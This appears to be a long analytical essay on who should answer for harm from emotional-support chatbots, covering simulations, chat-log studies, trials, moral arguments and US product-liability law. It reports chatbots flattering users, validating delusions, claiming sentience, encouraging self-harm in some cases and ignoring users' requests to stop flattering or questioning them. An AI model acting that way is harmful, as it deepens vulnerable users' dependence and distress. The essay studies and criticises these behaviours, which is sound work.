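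The most useful records would be the list of reward signals and their weights, the measures that decided each release, and the targets that determined managers' bonuses. A reward signal for session length, or a release that staff justified by usage despite a known problem, would support the claim that a company optimises for engagement. Evidence that it knowingly gave up usage to protect users would count against the claim. GPT-5 is a reasonable example of such evidence, because OpenAI released it although it was less validating and kept it as the default after users complained. The strength of that example depends on what OpenAI did to the model after the Code Orange. Companies rarely publish such records, so they are most likely to come out through a regulator's demand or a lawsuit.

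## Measuring harm that builds over weeks of use

Nobody can enforce a duty about design without being able to tell harmful designs from harmless ones. A regulator could ban closing questions, but it would not know whether the ban had protected anyone. A company's internal records can show what it was aiming for, but not what happened to Ruth's friendships.

The usual safety tests don't fill this gap, according to the viewpoint article by Morrin and four co-authors. Most tests grade only a conversation's final reply. Those that cover several turns tend to stop at five, while harmful spirals can run to hundreds of exchanges over days or weeks. The article proposes grading the whole trajectory. Testers would record when a chatbot first validated a doubtful belief, whether it later challenged that belief, and how the user's certainty changed.

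The article also argues that a transcript is not enough, because two people can write similar words in very different states of mind, and some of the patients at highest risk say the least. Researchers would therefore have to ask users after a conversation how certain and agitated they feel and how strongly they want to continue, then find out how they slept.

The article's central claim, that people can deteriorate without any overtly unsafe reply, is plausible, since even a polite conversation can keep someone awake. But the article presents no new data. The three fatal cases it describes all involve reported or alleged replies that a reviewer would probably have judged unsafe, so they are better evidence that harm builds slowly than that it can happen without an unsafe reply.

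### Simulated users

Simulation lets researchers study long conversations without putting anyone at risk. *TherapyProbe* (Chandra, Navneet and Zhang, 2026) tested three open-source mental health chatbots this way. A language model plays a user with a particular condition, attachment style and attitude to treatment. The program scores this user's distress, trust and willingness to confide, and updates the scores after every reply. A dismissive reply raises distress, and an empathic one lowers it. At each turn the simulated user makes one of six moves, such as seeking validation, showing scepticism or revealing a crisis. A search algorithm tries many sequences of moves and returns most often to those that have led to failures, while another model labels what went wrong.

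The chatbots had provided crisis resources in response to 85% to 92% of direct prompts about suicide, but the search still found 67 distinct ways for a conversation to go wrong. The most common type, with 19 examples, was a "validation spiral". The user says they feel hopeless, the chatbot calls this understandable, the user confides something darker, and the chatbot validates that too. Each reply looks kind, but after 12 to 15 turns the user is more hopeless than at the start.

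The researchers condensed these failures into 23 patterns, each with advice for designers. For example, they suggest that a chatbot offer a different perspective or a way of coping after a set number of consecutive validating replies. They also suggest that it add up warning signs across sessions and avoid lines such as "I'll be waiting to hear how it goes".

TherapyProbe can show that a failure is possible, but not how often it happens. When the simulated user chose its moves at random, the same amount of computing found only 29 failures, so the figure of 67 reflects the search as much as the chatbots. The simulation also can't show that validation makes people worse. One of the simulated user's six moves is to escalate distress, and the search favours whatever leads to failure, so the user's growing despair may come from the search rather than from validation. Three mental health practitioners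 did find the validation spirals concerning when they read the transcripts. Nobody has tested whether the design advice helps.

In a newer simulation that stays closer to real lives, *Remembering Is Not Enough*, Min, Chandra and colleagues (2026) built simulated users from chat histories donated by 22 people and ran each through 60 sessions with an assistant that had memory. In most runs, the user had a crisis halfway through. Across 14,256 simulations, the assistant rarely gave plainly bad advice. But after a crisis it often recommended steps the user was not ready for, especially when recovery had stalled, and it frequently left out things clinicians would expect, such as following up later. A reviewer would have to read beyond a single reply to notice the missing follow-up.

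Both studies used smaller open models, not the commercial products most people use. *Long-term Measurements* (Mitchell, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026), a review of research methods, adds that simulated users become less realistic over long periods and cannot reveal kinds of harm that are missing from the models' training data.

### Real conversations and reports of harm

Real chat logs avoid the problem of realism. For *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026), a Stanford-led team collected the logs of 19 people who had reported psychological harm or whose families had reported it. The logs contained 391,562 messages in 4,761 conversations, mostly with GPT-4o. One of the 19 died by suicide.

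The researchers read samples of the logs and drew up 53 codes to label what a message does, then later reduced them to 28. The codes cover flattery, affection, delusional content, the user's mental health, and talk of harming oneself or others. A language model applied them to every message. The researchers checked 560 of its decisions, and 77.9% matched the human majority.

| What the message did | How often |
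|---|---|
| User showed delusional thinking | 15.5% of user messages |
| Chatbot attached grand significance to the user or their ideas | 37.5% of chatbot messages |
| Chatbot presented itself as sentient | 21.2% of chatbot messages |
| User expressed thoughts of suicide or self-harm | 69 messages |
| Chatbot then discouraged self-harm or pointed to help | 56.4% of those cases |
| Chatbot then encouraged or facilitated self-harm | 9.9% of those cases |

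The paper gives two figures for how often the chatbot encouraged violent thoughts, 17% and 33.3%. The lower figure may be a mix-up with the 16.7% of cases in which the chatbot discouraged them.

Conversations lasted more than twice as long, on average, after the user or the chatbot expressed romantic interest. Affection may keep people talking, or people who are already absorbed may become affectionate. A bigger limitation is that the researchers excluded any log without signs of delusion and had no logs from heavy users who came to no harm. They can therefore describe what a spiral looks like, but they can't determine whether flattery was more common in these conversations than in ordinary ones, or what caused the harm.

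Collections of incident reports have similar strengths and weaknesses. *Delusions and Harms Associated With AI Chatbot Use* (Morrin, Soundararajan and colleagues, 2026) analysed 185 accounts that a support group, the Human Line Project, gathered through an online form. Clinicians found descriptions of delusions in 102 accounts, and in 50 of those the chatbot reportedly validated the beliefs. More than half of the 185 accounts mentioned isolation, and four, all from people close to the user, described a death by suicide. The median length of chatbot use was 12 months among the 64 accounts that included it.

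Most of the harms with a known date began between April and September 2025. That April, OpenAI released its sycophantic GPT-4o update and extended ChatGPT's memory across conversations. These changes may have contributed, but more people were using chatbots by then, and a reporting form that opened in August 2025 would mostly attract reports of recent events. The researchers describe their findings as early warning signals, not as evidence of cause or frequency.

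### Surveys that follow the same people

Surveying the same people again can show what came first, which a single survey cannot. *Living with AI Companions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 1,182 users of Character.AI and reached 439 of them again about a year later. People who had used it intensively at the start tended to still do so, and to use it more for companionship. Those with higher use at the second survey spent less time with other people in person and had lower wellbeing.

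However, heavy use at the start did not directly predict lower wellbeing a year later. The link was indirect, through use at the second survey, which also measured time with other people and wellbeing. The study therefore can't establish whether the chatbot displaced friends or people with fewer friends kept using it. The indirect effects were small, at 0.02 to 0.03 standard deviations. Of the original group, 63% did not return, and if those whose lives had gone worst were the least likely to answer, the survey would understate the harm.

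### How large a trial would have to be

An A/B test solves most of these problems, because the groups should differ only in the version they use. But the test would need a very large number of users to detect changes in rare outcomes, such as a design feature that raised hospital admissions after a suicide attempt from 10 to 12 in every 100,000 users over the period of the trial.

Researchers usually want 80% power, meaning a four-in-five chance of detecting a real difference, and a 5% significance level, meaning a one-in-twenty chance of finding a difference where none exists. For rare outcomes, the number of users needed in each group is roughly

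7.85 × (*p*₁ + *p*₂) ÷ (*p*₂ − *p*₁)²

where *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the two rates, and 7.85 is the square of 1.96 + 0.84, the values that correspond to the 5% level and 80% power. Here the rates add up to 0.00022 and differ by 0.00002, which gives about 4.3 million users in each group. With that many people, researchers would expect about 432 cases in one group and 518 in the other. Chance alone would typically shift the gap by about 31 cases, so a gap of 86 would usually stand out.

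Even a rise of two in 100,000 would mean 20,000 more people harmed among a billion users. The table compares this rise with other outcomes a trial could measure. The rates are assumptions, except 150 per 100,000, which is OpenAI's weekly estimate.

| Outcome | Rates compared | Users needed in each group |
|---|---|---|
| Serious outcome, every case found | 10 and 12 per 100,000 | 4.3 million |
| Serious outcome, one case in four found | 2.5 and 3 per 100,000 | 17.3 million |
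| Explicit signs of suicidal planning in chats | 150 and 180 per 100,000 | 287,000 |
| A common problem, such as regularly losing sleep to the chatbot | 10% and 12% | 3,800 |

Only the company can run the largest of these trials, which would extend the A/B tests it already uses. Two groups of 4.3 million would be less than 1% of ChatGPT's weekly users, but a small companion app might not have enough users. OpenAI could not complete the trial alone, because its logs don't record hospital admissions. It would need users' consent to link their accounts to health records, and people who agreed might differ from those who refused.

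Of every 12 people harmed in the worse group, about ten would have been harmed anyway, and even a successful trial could not identify the other two. The difference between the groups is enough for a regulator to act on, but a court has to decide what caused a particular person's harm.

Trials of more common outcomes need far fewer people, and companies could add these outcomes to tests they already run. Examples include loneliness, lost sleep, time spent with other people, and failed attempts to cut down on chatbot use. However, these substitutes might change when the serious outcome doesn't, or the reverse. For example, a warmer chatbot might lead more people to admit to suicidal thoughts they already had, which would look like harm in the logs, while a colder one might look safer because people had stopped confiding in it. Questionnaires have problems too. *Always Want to Use it for Everything*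 (2026) found that current measures of AI dependence did not match how dependent young adults felt. A trial should therefore measure several of these outcomes, including at least one that doesn't depend on what people tell the chatbot.

### What outsiders would need

Independent researchers lack basic facts about the products they study. In an earlier study of Character.AI, Zhang and colleagues could not tell whether changes to its design or moderation had affected their results, because they had no access to the company's records of those changes. Companies could cheaply publish a dated list of changes to models, memory and notifications without revealing anything about users. If a company introduced a change in some countries before others, researchers could also compare what happened in each.

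Incident reports would be more useful if they came from companies as well as support groups. Moore and colleagues want companies to share anonymised records of harmful events with researchers and health authorities, including borderline cases in which nobody reported harm. Those cases could serve as the comparison group that their study lacked. The Stanford policy brief recommends independent evaluators, mandatory reporting of safety results, and access to models for outside auditors. With access to a model, auditors could repeat a simulation like TherapyProbe, but they would need usage data to check what happened to real people.

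The main objection is privacy. Ruth did not write to her chatbot for strangers to study, and removing her name would not hide the details of her job and her quarrel, which could identify her. Morrin's viewpoint article accepts this risk and proposes studying transcripts that people consent to donate. Researchers would use as little data as possible, keep identities separate from conversations, and work in secure systems with strict access controls.

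Mitchell and colleagues suggest technical protections such as local differential privacy, which adds random errors to each person's data before it leaves their device. The errors make individual answers unreliable but leave averages across many people usable. The method works better for common outcomes than for rare ones. If an outcome affected ten in every 100,000 users and each device gave a false answer one time in four, about 25,000 of them would appear to have had it. Studies of rare harms would therefore need unaltered records under restricted access.

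Much of this work doesn't require anyone to read conversations. An auditor could write the analysis, have the company run it on its own systems, and receive only a table of totals. The auditor would still need a way to check that the company used the right data.

### Breaks, limits and help with stopping

Several design standards could apply before anyone knows how much harm a product does. One is the break reminder, which OpenAI already uses in long ChatGPT sessions. 9to5Mac's *OpenAI updating ChatGPT to encourage healthier use* (2025) quotes the company as saying it would keep adjusting when and how the reminders appear, but OpenAI does not appear to have published a test of whether they work. A reminder might do little for Ruth if it ended her session at midnight but she still came back every night.

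Vecchione and colleagues found that the people they interviewed often came to recognise their reliance, but this rarely led them to stop, partly because they had few alternatives. This is also a problem for reminders, which are based on the assumption that people continue because they haven't noticed what they are doing. In an opinion paper described in UW-Milwaukee's *Reminding people they’re talking to chatbots may be ineffective or even harmful*, the public health researcher Linnea Laestadius and a colleague argue that reminders that the chatbot is not human could add to the distress of people who are already isolated. They call for research on the timing and wording of these messages.

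A session limit is harder to ignore than a reminder. Microsoft temporarily capped the length of chats with its Bing chatbot in 2023 because long conversations strayed from the intended tone, not to reduce reliance. A cap could send people to another chatbot or cut someone off at a bad moment. Unplanned disconnections on crisis lines can interrupt efforts to calm a caller, according to Morrin's article, although this doesn't prove that a chatbot limit would do the same. A chatbot could exempt conversations that show signs of danger and warn users before the limit takes effect.

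*AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to testing a long break. The researchers randomly assigned 625 regular ChatGPT users in the United States to give up AI assistants for either 14 days or one day, and used software to block more than 30 assistants. Loneliness fell by 0.10 standard deviations more in the two-week group, which also saw more people in person. The researchers found no effect on mood or general wellbeing. Two weeks after the break ended, the difference in loneliness was 0.16 standard deviations, though only 442 people answered that survey.

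This is good evidence that giving up AI can make people slightly less lonely, but weaker evidence about emotional support. Productivity was the most frequent use for 84.4% of participants, and some of the benefit may have come from asking colleagues and relatives for help with ordinary tasks. Participants knew they were giving something up and may have expected to become more sociable. They had also agreed to stop for $40 a week, which probably excluded the people who would find stopping hardest. Because participants gave up AI entirely, the study cannot show which feature made the difference or whether a gentler limit would help.

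People who struggle to stop using a chatbot may do better if they replace it with another activity than if they only quit. *The AI Genie Phenomenon and Three Types of AI Chatbot Addiction* (2026) examined 79 Reddit posts about attempts to recover from overuse. The most common approach was to just stop, often by deleting the app, with mixed results. Taking up a hobby, or an activity with a similar appeal to the chatbot, seemed to work better, but only 20 posts described either one, and people who succeed may be more likely to write about it.

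A company could test ways to help its users stop chatting late at night. It could offer a random half of those who talk to the chatbot late every night a way to set their own cut-off time and a prompt to plan something with a friend. A month later, it could compare the two groups' sleep, loneliness and time with other people. The comparison would need to include people who declined the offer, because counting only those who accepted would mostly measure who was ready to change.

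## The moral case for holding designers answerable, and the objections

A trial could prove a chatbot feature harmful without settling who should answer for the harm. The candidates include the company, the user, and a government that left people without affordable care. Arguments for choosing among them usually appeal to one of four grounds: control over the cause, ability to foresee the harm, benefit from the activity, or lowest cost of prevention.

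### Four grounds for assigning responsibility

Control and foresight are the traditional conditions for blame. Benefit also matters, because it seems unfair for a company to keep the profits of an activity while other people suffer the harm, even if the company was careful.

The idea of assigning responsibility by the cost of prevention comes from the legal scholar Guido Calabresi, who wanted accident law to reduce the total cost of accidents. Pardolesi and Tassone explain in *Guido Calabresi on Torts* (2008) that this total included the costs of injuries and precautions, of spreading losses, and of running the legal system. He proposed that the "cheapest cost avoider" should pay, regardless of fault. Hirschoff and Calabresi asked in *Toward a Test for Strict Liability in Torts* (1972) which party is "in the best position to make the cost-benefit analysis" and to act on it.

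Suppose a chatbot with one million users ends its replies with a question, and removing these questions would cost the company $200,000 a year. If each user instead spent ten minutes working out how to turn them off, at $15 an hour, the total would be $2.5 million, so the company can avoid the problem far more cheaply than its users can.

Whether the company was careless is harder to say. A common test of negligence compares the cost of a precaution with the harm it is expected to prevent. If a serious harm costs $1 million, dropping the question is worthwhile once it prevents more than one such harm every five years. Among a million users, no trial could detect an effect that small. Under Calabresi's approach, a court would not need to know the size of the effect, because the company would pay for the injuries its product caused and decide for itself whether the precaution was worth taking.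 But the injured person would still have to prove that the product caused the injury.

Pardolesi and Tassone describe a 2003 ruling in which a court in Venice held the Italian education ministry liable after a girl fell against a glass wall in a school gym and was badly hurt. The judge reasoned that the ministry could control the risk, while the girl could have avoided it only by giving up the class. Similarly, someone who depends on a chatbot for support may be able to avoid a harmful feature only by giving up the support.

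The cheapest cost avoider does not always deserve blame. A phone maker might cheaply prevent late-night chatbot use by locking apps at midnight, but few people would blame it for Ruth's lost sleep. Fletcher (1972), in *Fairness and Utility in Tort Theory*, described an alternative based on the risks people impose on each other. That alternative favours holding the chatbot company responsible, because the company exposes Ruth to a risk she does not impose on it.

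The table applies each ground to the company at the three layers, and to the user.

| Ground | Company: output layer | Company: crisis-response layer | Company: design and incentive layer | User |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Control over the cause** | It trains and filters the model but does not choose each sentence. | Often weak, because many crises start elsewhere. | Strong. It chooses the features, training goals and targets. | The user decides when to open the app and what to write, though habit and distress can weaken this control. |
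| **Ability to foresee the harm** | It knows that some replies will be bad, but not which. | Very strong once a user explicitly mentions suicide. | It can expect some users to become dependent, but not say who. | Many users sense a risk, but few know how the product works. |
| **Benefit from the activity** | A single reply earns very little. | A crisis response mostly costs money. | Depends on how far longer or more regular use raises revenue. | Comfort, advice and company. |
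| **Lowest cost of prevention** | One change to training or filters protects everyone. | The company may be the only party that knows about the danger. | Low for a closing question, higher for a warm manner that people value. | Closing the app is easy on a good day and hard on a bad one. |

The grounds for responsibility lead to the most different conclusions in crises. Someone whose partner has just left may open a chatbot for the first time at 2 a.m. and write that they want to die. The company did not cause the crisis and will earn almost nothing from the conversation, so it has little responsibility on the grounds of control or benefit. But it has received the message and can easily respond. Its duty is closer to a duty to rescue than to a duty to repair harm it caused.

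A company controls its chatbot's design and can foresee the harm it may cause, which supports holding the company accountable, but how much it benefits from the design depends on its revenue model. A charity could earn nothing from a chatbot and still design it badly. Users would also lose more from the removal of some features than others, so a company might deserve more blame for keeping a feature that only prolongs use than for a warm manner that comforts most users and harms a few.

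Users also contribute to many of these harms, if only by choosing what to write. Sharkey (2024), in *Products Liability for Artificial Intelligence*, argues that this need not excuse the maker. Among other examples, the essay cites a US Supreme Court case about a company that made turbines. Another manufacturer's asbestos parts were later added to them. The Court decided that the turbine maker could be responsible for failing to warn workers, since it would often be better placed to do so than the parts manufacturer.

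*Operational Agency* (2026) proposes a way to divide responsibility between developer and user. It would treat a developer as knowing about any risk that appeared in its own logs or assessments, but would usually reduce the developer's responsibility if a user deliberately bypassed sound safeguards. That exception makes sense when the user wants to harm others, but it fits emotional support less well, because a person in danger may disguise a question as fiction, and companies already know that people do this.

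### The argument for moving accountability upstream

Vecchione and colleagues make the fullest case for holding companies accountable for design. Their six-month study, published in May 2026, included 18 interviews, eight diaries, focus groups with seven participants, and exit interviews with eight.

Participants valued being able to talk immediately, without judgment and at little cost, and some said the chatbot helped them put their feelings into words. For most, it filled gaps in their existing support, such as the hours when a therapist was unavailable, rather than replacing that support.

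Users also described features they disliked. One complained that the chatbot "won't let you have the last word". Another told it to stop asking questions, and it still replied, saying it would not bother them any more. Many had given the chatbot standing instructions not to flatter them, but some still had to keep correcting it. Sessions recorded in the diaries lasted from 15 minutes to four hours. One woman said that the constant questions made her "spiral worse" and that a human therapist later resolved the problem.

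The paper doesn't set out its argument step by step, but one can reconstruct it like this:

1. People turn to general-purpose chatbots for emotional support largely because other support is unavailable, unaffordable or socially costly.
2. Harms such as dependence and one-sided thinking build up over weeks, even if each reply looks acceptable.
3. Warmth, validation by default, constant availability and weak stopping points contribute to these harms, and companies benefit from the engagement they produce.
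4. Companies can foresee the harms and change the features, while users often recognise the risks but cannot easily protect themselves or find help elsewhere.
5. Checks on single replies miss gradual harm, and crisis responses begin after much of it has happened.
6. Accountability belongs where someone could have foreseen and prevented the harm.
7. Accountability therefore belongs with design and incentives "rather than at the output or crisis-response layer".

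The sixth step is the moral principle that connects the findings to the conclusion. The paper comes closest to stating it in the line "Harm that can be anticipated is harm that can be designed against", which combines foresight with the ability to prevent harm. The paper also appeals to benefit when it criticises companies for profiting from engagement.

### How well the evidence supports it

The interviews are good evidence of why these 18 volunteers turned to chatbots, but not of how common their reasons are. In the survey by Varadarajan and colleagues, most participants were in therapy, on psychiatric medication or both, so a lack of professional care cannot explain all of the chatbot use.

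There is less evidence that harm builds up over weeks. Only eight people kept diaries, while the others mostly described their use from memory. The sample leaves out people who used a chatbot for a month and happily stopped, as well as people in acute distress. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) also describes the wider evidence on general-purpose AI and mental health as limited, with small samples and a lack of long-term studies.

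Interviews also cannot establish that particular features caused the harm. Experiments support parts of that causal claim, especially for validation, but most of the measured effects are small.

The claim about foresight and prevention is the best supported. The GPT-4o update had already shown the risk of training on user approval, and the participants' workarounds show how hard it can be for users to protect themselves, especially when they are upset.

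Vecchione and colleagues disclose that they began with the view that existing AI governance is inadequate for emotional support, and they ask readers to take this into account. A second coder helped label the interviews, which reduces the risk that one person's expectations shaped the findings. But using a second coder doesn't test whether those findings support a conclusion about accountability, and that conclusion is close to the view the researchers started with.

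The argument also goes too far at that step. If checks on replies miss gradual harm, companies need another duty that covers it, but that doesn't mean they should stop answering for replies. A chatbot that encourages someone to die has failed that person even if every feature was well designed. Someone who first opens a chatbot during a crisis has no history of use, so a design duty aimed at gradual harm would not protect them. Because the study excluded people in acute distress, it could not show that accountability for crisis responses matters less.

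A supporter could answer that companies and regulators have limited attention, and that visible safeguards such as hotline messages let a company look responsible while leaving a harmful design in place. Vecchione and colleagues similarly say that relying on crisis detection reflects a "liability-first approach to care". This is a good reason not to treat a crisis procedure as enough, but it does little to justify dropping the duty to have one.

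The paper recommends crisis-response duties as well as design changes. It calls for ways to hand over users in serious distress to other help, and for companies to report how long each handover takes and how often their detectors are wrong. These proposals therefore support adding a duty about design, even though the paper's conclusion is worded as if that duty should replace the others.

### Responsibility without control over every reply

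In *The Sorrows of Young Chatbot Users* (2026), Voinea, Register and colleagues, philosophers and ethicists based partly at Oxford, argue that a company's responsibility for the results of its chatbot's replies is not reduced because it does not write them and cannot predict them all. The title refers to Goethe's *The Sorrows of Young Werther* (1774), a novel that was followed by reports of more suicides among young men.

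One proposal is that using a chatbot is a way of engaging with a fictional character. It draws on the philosopher Kendall Walton's comparison of fiction to children's make-believe. Children playing doctor can use a cup as a stethoscope, and readers use the text of a novel as a similar prop for their imagination. People can have strong feelings about a character they know isn't real. Unlike a novel's text, however, a chatbot's text changes in response to the user, so the user and the chatbot create the story together.

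Although a chatbot company has less control over content than a novelist or a game developer, it can monitor individual conversations and change the product at any time. Novelists control every word they write, but once a book is out they cannot change the copies people own or see how each reader is reacting. Game developers give players some freedom but can update a game and study how people play it, as Riot Games did when it used data from *League of Legends* to identify abusive behaviour and intervene. Chatbots also lack the natural stopping points of a chapter or a level.

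Under the minimal standard that Voinea and colleagues use, a person or company is responsible for a harm if a reasonably prudent person or company could have foreseen it and taken steps to prevent it. A chatbot company can be responsible under this standard even if it could not predict any particular reply. It may not know which users will become too attached, but it can expect that some will.

They add that companies make this more likely by designing "leaky" fiction, which weakens the boundary between the story and real life. When a chatbot says it missed the user yesterday, it draws on the obligations of a real relationship, in an app that looks like the one the user's friends write in. The company has to take reasonable steps to prevent harm, though it does not have to prevent every harm. If grave harms recur despite those steps, the responsible choice may be to withdraw the product.

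The comparison with fiction fits companion apps better than it fits Ruth's case. When she asks whether she was right to stop speaking to her colleague, she wants a real answer and isn't pretending. Someone who sincerely believes that a chatbot is conscious isn't pretending either. But the case for holding designers responsible depends on their foresight and control, so it doesn't need the comparison.

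This argument depends on the company keeping that control. A developer that publishes a model for others to run on their own computers can no longer monitor conversations or update every copy. Its position is closer to the novelist's, although it still chose how to train the model. When companies run their own chatbots, more monitoring also intrudes further on private conversations.

Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility gap*, reached nearly the opposite conclusion about machines that learn. He argued that people are responsible for a machine only if they have enough control over it. The manual for an ordinary machine describes how it will behave. The operator is responsible for how they use the machine, and the manufacturer is responsible if it behaves differently. A machine that keeps learning after it is sold can behave in ways that neither of them could predict.

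One of Matthias's examples is an elevator system that learns the traffic patterns in an office tower. One day it leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, and the missed meeting costs a lot of money. The manufacturer did not program that decision and could not have predicted it. Such a system learns by trial and error, so mistakes are part of how it works. Matthias concluded that nobody has enough control over actions like this to be fairly blamed for them, and he called the result a responsibility gap.

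The two arguments differ over what a company has to foresee. Matthias noted that a manufacturer can predict failures statistically but did not think this helped, because knowing that 97% of elevators work almost perfectly doesn't prevent a particular mistake. That is true, but a company also decides whether to sell a product with a known rate of mistakes. A drug maker may know that one patient in 10,000 will have a severe reaction without knowing who. It can still answer for selling the drug and for what it told patients. Matthias came close to accepting this in a footnote, saying that the manufacturer might be responsible for selling the elevators without properly advertising their dangers.

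Chatbots also differ from his elevator in that the model behind a chatbot usually stays the same until the company replaces it, although memory and the conversation so far affect its replies. The company can therefore test each version before release and compare versions with and without a suspect feature.

Matthias's argument is most convincing for a single bizarre reply that no reasonable test would have revealed, and least convincing for a feature or target that the company chose deliberately. To that extent, it supports accountability at the design layer. But a company can also measure how often its chatbot gives dangerous replies, and it is fair to hold the company responsible for releasing one that gives them often.

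### Adults who value the company

Adults are free to keep company that other people think is bad for them, and many say chatbots do them good. Teo, Porsdam Mann and Jurcys, in *The Ethical and Legal Complexities of Regulating Companion AI Chatbots*, note reported benefits for loneliness and mental health. If a widower enjoys talking to a warm chatbot every evening, a regulator who makes it colder to protect him overrides a choice the widower is entitled to make.

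This objection is strongest against broad restrictions. Dignum, Ericson and Tucker (2025), in *AI Chatbots Are Not Therapists. Reducing Harm Requires Regulation*, place responsibility first with makers and regulators because they think it unfair to expect individuals to resist systems built to encourage reliance. They propose rules such as daily caps, no memory of past chats and no simulated empathy, but acknowledge that frustrated users may find workarounds or move to providers without such safeguards. These rules would remove most of what the widower values, and the trials so far have not shown that such companionship harms the average adult.

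Respect for users' choices can also support duties about design. Several people in the study by Vecchione and colleagues wanted fewer questions, more disagreement or a clear end to the conversation, but the chatbot kept returning to its defaults. A company would respect their choices by providing settings that work and last.

One participant had built a romantic companion in ChatGPT, knowing it wasn't real. He said OpenAI had "lobotomized" the character when it withdrew GPT-4o. If he was entitled to choose that relationship, that is a reason to give users notice of such changes and some say in them.

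Flattery is a harder case because a small majority preferred it in Ibrahim and colleagues' blind comparison. Vecchione and colleagues describe continued use as a constrained choice, since many people have few alternatives. But taking away the best of a few poor options can leave someone worse off.

A useful test may be whether users would still want a feature if they understood its effects and why the company included it. A tactic that delays users who are saying goodbye would probably fail, while a warm manner would often pass. Flattery might pass for some users. A company could offer it to them as a setting with a plain description of the risks, but it would still be accountable if it made flattery the default for everyone else. This doesn't justify exposing children to the same risks, because the objection depends on an adult's right to choose.

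### A shortage of care

Vecchione and colleagues cite figures showing that 60% of US therapists were not taking new patients in 2022 and that the average wait for behavioural health services was 48 days in 2025. Chatbot companies did not create this shortage, so it can seem unfair for a government that failed to provide care to penalise a company whose product people use instead. If the company reacts by refusing emotional conversations, people with no alternative will lose the most.

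A public failure to provide care doesn't settle how a company should treat the people who use its product as a substitute. If the water supply fails, a company selling bottled water has no duty to repair the pipes, but it must still sell clean water. It could not excuse contaminated bottles by saying that its customers had nothing else to drink. Their lack of alternatives would make its carelessness worse.

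The shortage can also shift responsibility onto users. *What if AI systems weren't chatbots?* (2026) applies the idea of a "moral crumple zone", in which the people closest to an automated system take the blame for its failures, much as the front of a car absorbs a crash. A user who becomes dependent on a chatbot may be told they should have known better than to confide in it. Writing about AI in general, Maitra, Lang and Hernández Jurado argue in *How Shifting Responsibility for AI Harms Undermines Democratic Accountability* (2025) that moralising about individuals' use of AI diverts attention from corporations and governments.

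The shortage does affect the standard a company should meet. It is fairer to compare a chatbot with the same chatbot without the suspect feature than with a good therapist or with no support at all. The first alternative would be too strict, because the user cannot afford the therapist, and the second would be too lenient, because the company could often make a safer chatbot.

The shortage also limits what better design can achieve, because removing a chatbot's closing question would not shorten a waiting list. Governments remain answerable for the shortage even if they impose duties on companies.

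### Responsibility that falls on nobody in particular

Hundreds of people may contribute to a chatbot's design, and each may have acted reasonably. Philosophers call this the problem of many hands. For example, the engineers behind any one change in the GPT-4o update could reasonably say that their change had looked beneficial by itself. *Uncovering the gap* (2025) argues that the responsibility gap for AI comes down either to the problem of many hands or to the question of whether a group can be responsible.

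When responsibility is unclear, some people blame the machine. *The Siren Song of LLMs* (2025) asked participants about manipulative chatbot designs. In a scenario about a model with opaque reasoning, 13 participants held the model responsible, 11 the company and two the user. One participant said a disclaimer put the company in a "grey area".

People who first blame an AI for harm may later shift that blame to the victim. Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?*, asked 199 US adults to act as jurors in cases of accidental harm involving AI, such as a voice-cloning scam and the loss of business data. Participants divided 100% of the fault among the victim, the company that ran the AI, the person using it and the AI itself. The researchers then told them that an AI cannot legally be at fault and asked them to divide the fault again among the other three.

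About 36% of participants had blamed the AI in at least one case. One of them assigned 40% of the fault to the company, 35% to the user, 10% to the victim and 15% to the AI. Moving the AI's share to the company would have raised the company to 55%, but this participant instead lowered the company to 30% and raised the user to 45% and the victim to 25%.

In 71 of the 97 verdicts that blamed the AI, at least part of its share moved to the victim or the user. Some increase is expected, because the remaining shares have to add up to 100% without the AI. Even after allowing for that, blame shifted from the company to the victim or user in 26 of 95 verdicts. Some of this movement may be ordinary inconsistency, because the study had no comparison group that divided the fault twice with the AI included both times. None of the cases concerned emotional support, where the user is usually also the victim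 and could receive both shares.

The same disagreement appears in *Garcia*, a lawsuit against Character.AI over a teenager's death. According to *How Should the Law Treat Future AI Systems?* (2025), the complaint alleges that the company is responsible even though it does not precisely control what its chatbots write. The company's motion to dismiss implied that the user was responsible instead.

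The objection is right that a design may have no single author, but a company can answer for it as an organisation. It can pay compensation and change the product even if no employee deserves much blame. Moral blame also doesn't have to add up to 100% the way the jurors' verdicts did. A manager who ignored a warning is no less blameworthy because a colleague ignored it too.

If only the company is held responsible, shareholders may pay for a decision that the people who made it have forgotten. But some decisions can be traced to individuals, including the choice of performance indicators and the approval of each release. *Harmful Traits of AI Companions* (2025) suggests that performance indicators, hiring and staff evaluation can strongly affect whether a company produces a responsible companion. A company could record who made each decision, what they knew about the risks and why they went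 ahead. The record would be useful only if those people had the power to refuse, since otherwise it might just identify a junior employee to blame.

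## How courts decide what was at fault

A company can deserve blame for a harm without owing anyone damages. To win damages, an injured user or a bereaved family has to bring a claim that the law already recognises and prove each part of it.

### What each claim requires

Families suing chatbot companies usually claim design defect, failure to warn and negligence. A design defect is a fault in the plan for a whole product line, not in one badly made unit. Courts generally apply strict liability to such defects, so the company must pay for the injuries they cause even if it was careful. In a failure-to-warn claim, the family argues that the company knew or could have known of a danger and didn't tell users. For negligence, the family must show that the company owed the user a duty of care and did less than a reasonable company would have done.

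If Ruth sued over the question that ended each of the chatbot's replies, her design claim would depend on the question and how it affected her. Her claim about warnings would depend on whether anyone had told her that the chatbot could become hard to stop using. To prove negligence, her lawyers would want the company's emails and test results, to see whether staff had kept the question despite signs that it was keeping people awake.

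A warning also has to match the danger. *Lyons v. OpenAI* concerns a man who killed his mother and then himself in August 2025, after ChatGPT allegedly reinforced his paranoid delusions for months. His estate sued in federal court over his suicide, while a state case concerns his mother's death. OpenAI asked Judge Richard Seeborg to dismiss or pause the federal case because of the state one. He refused in April 2026, partly because OpenAI may have known different things about the risk of suicide and the risk to other people, according to Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026).

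### California's two tests for a defect

Many of the cases against OpenAI are in California, whose courts have used two tests for a design defect since *Barker v. Lull Engineering* (1978). A claimant can win under either test.

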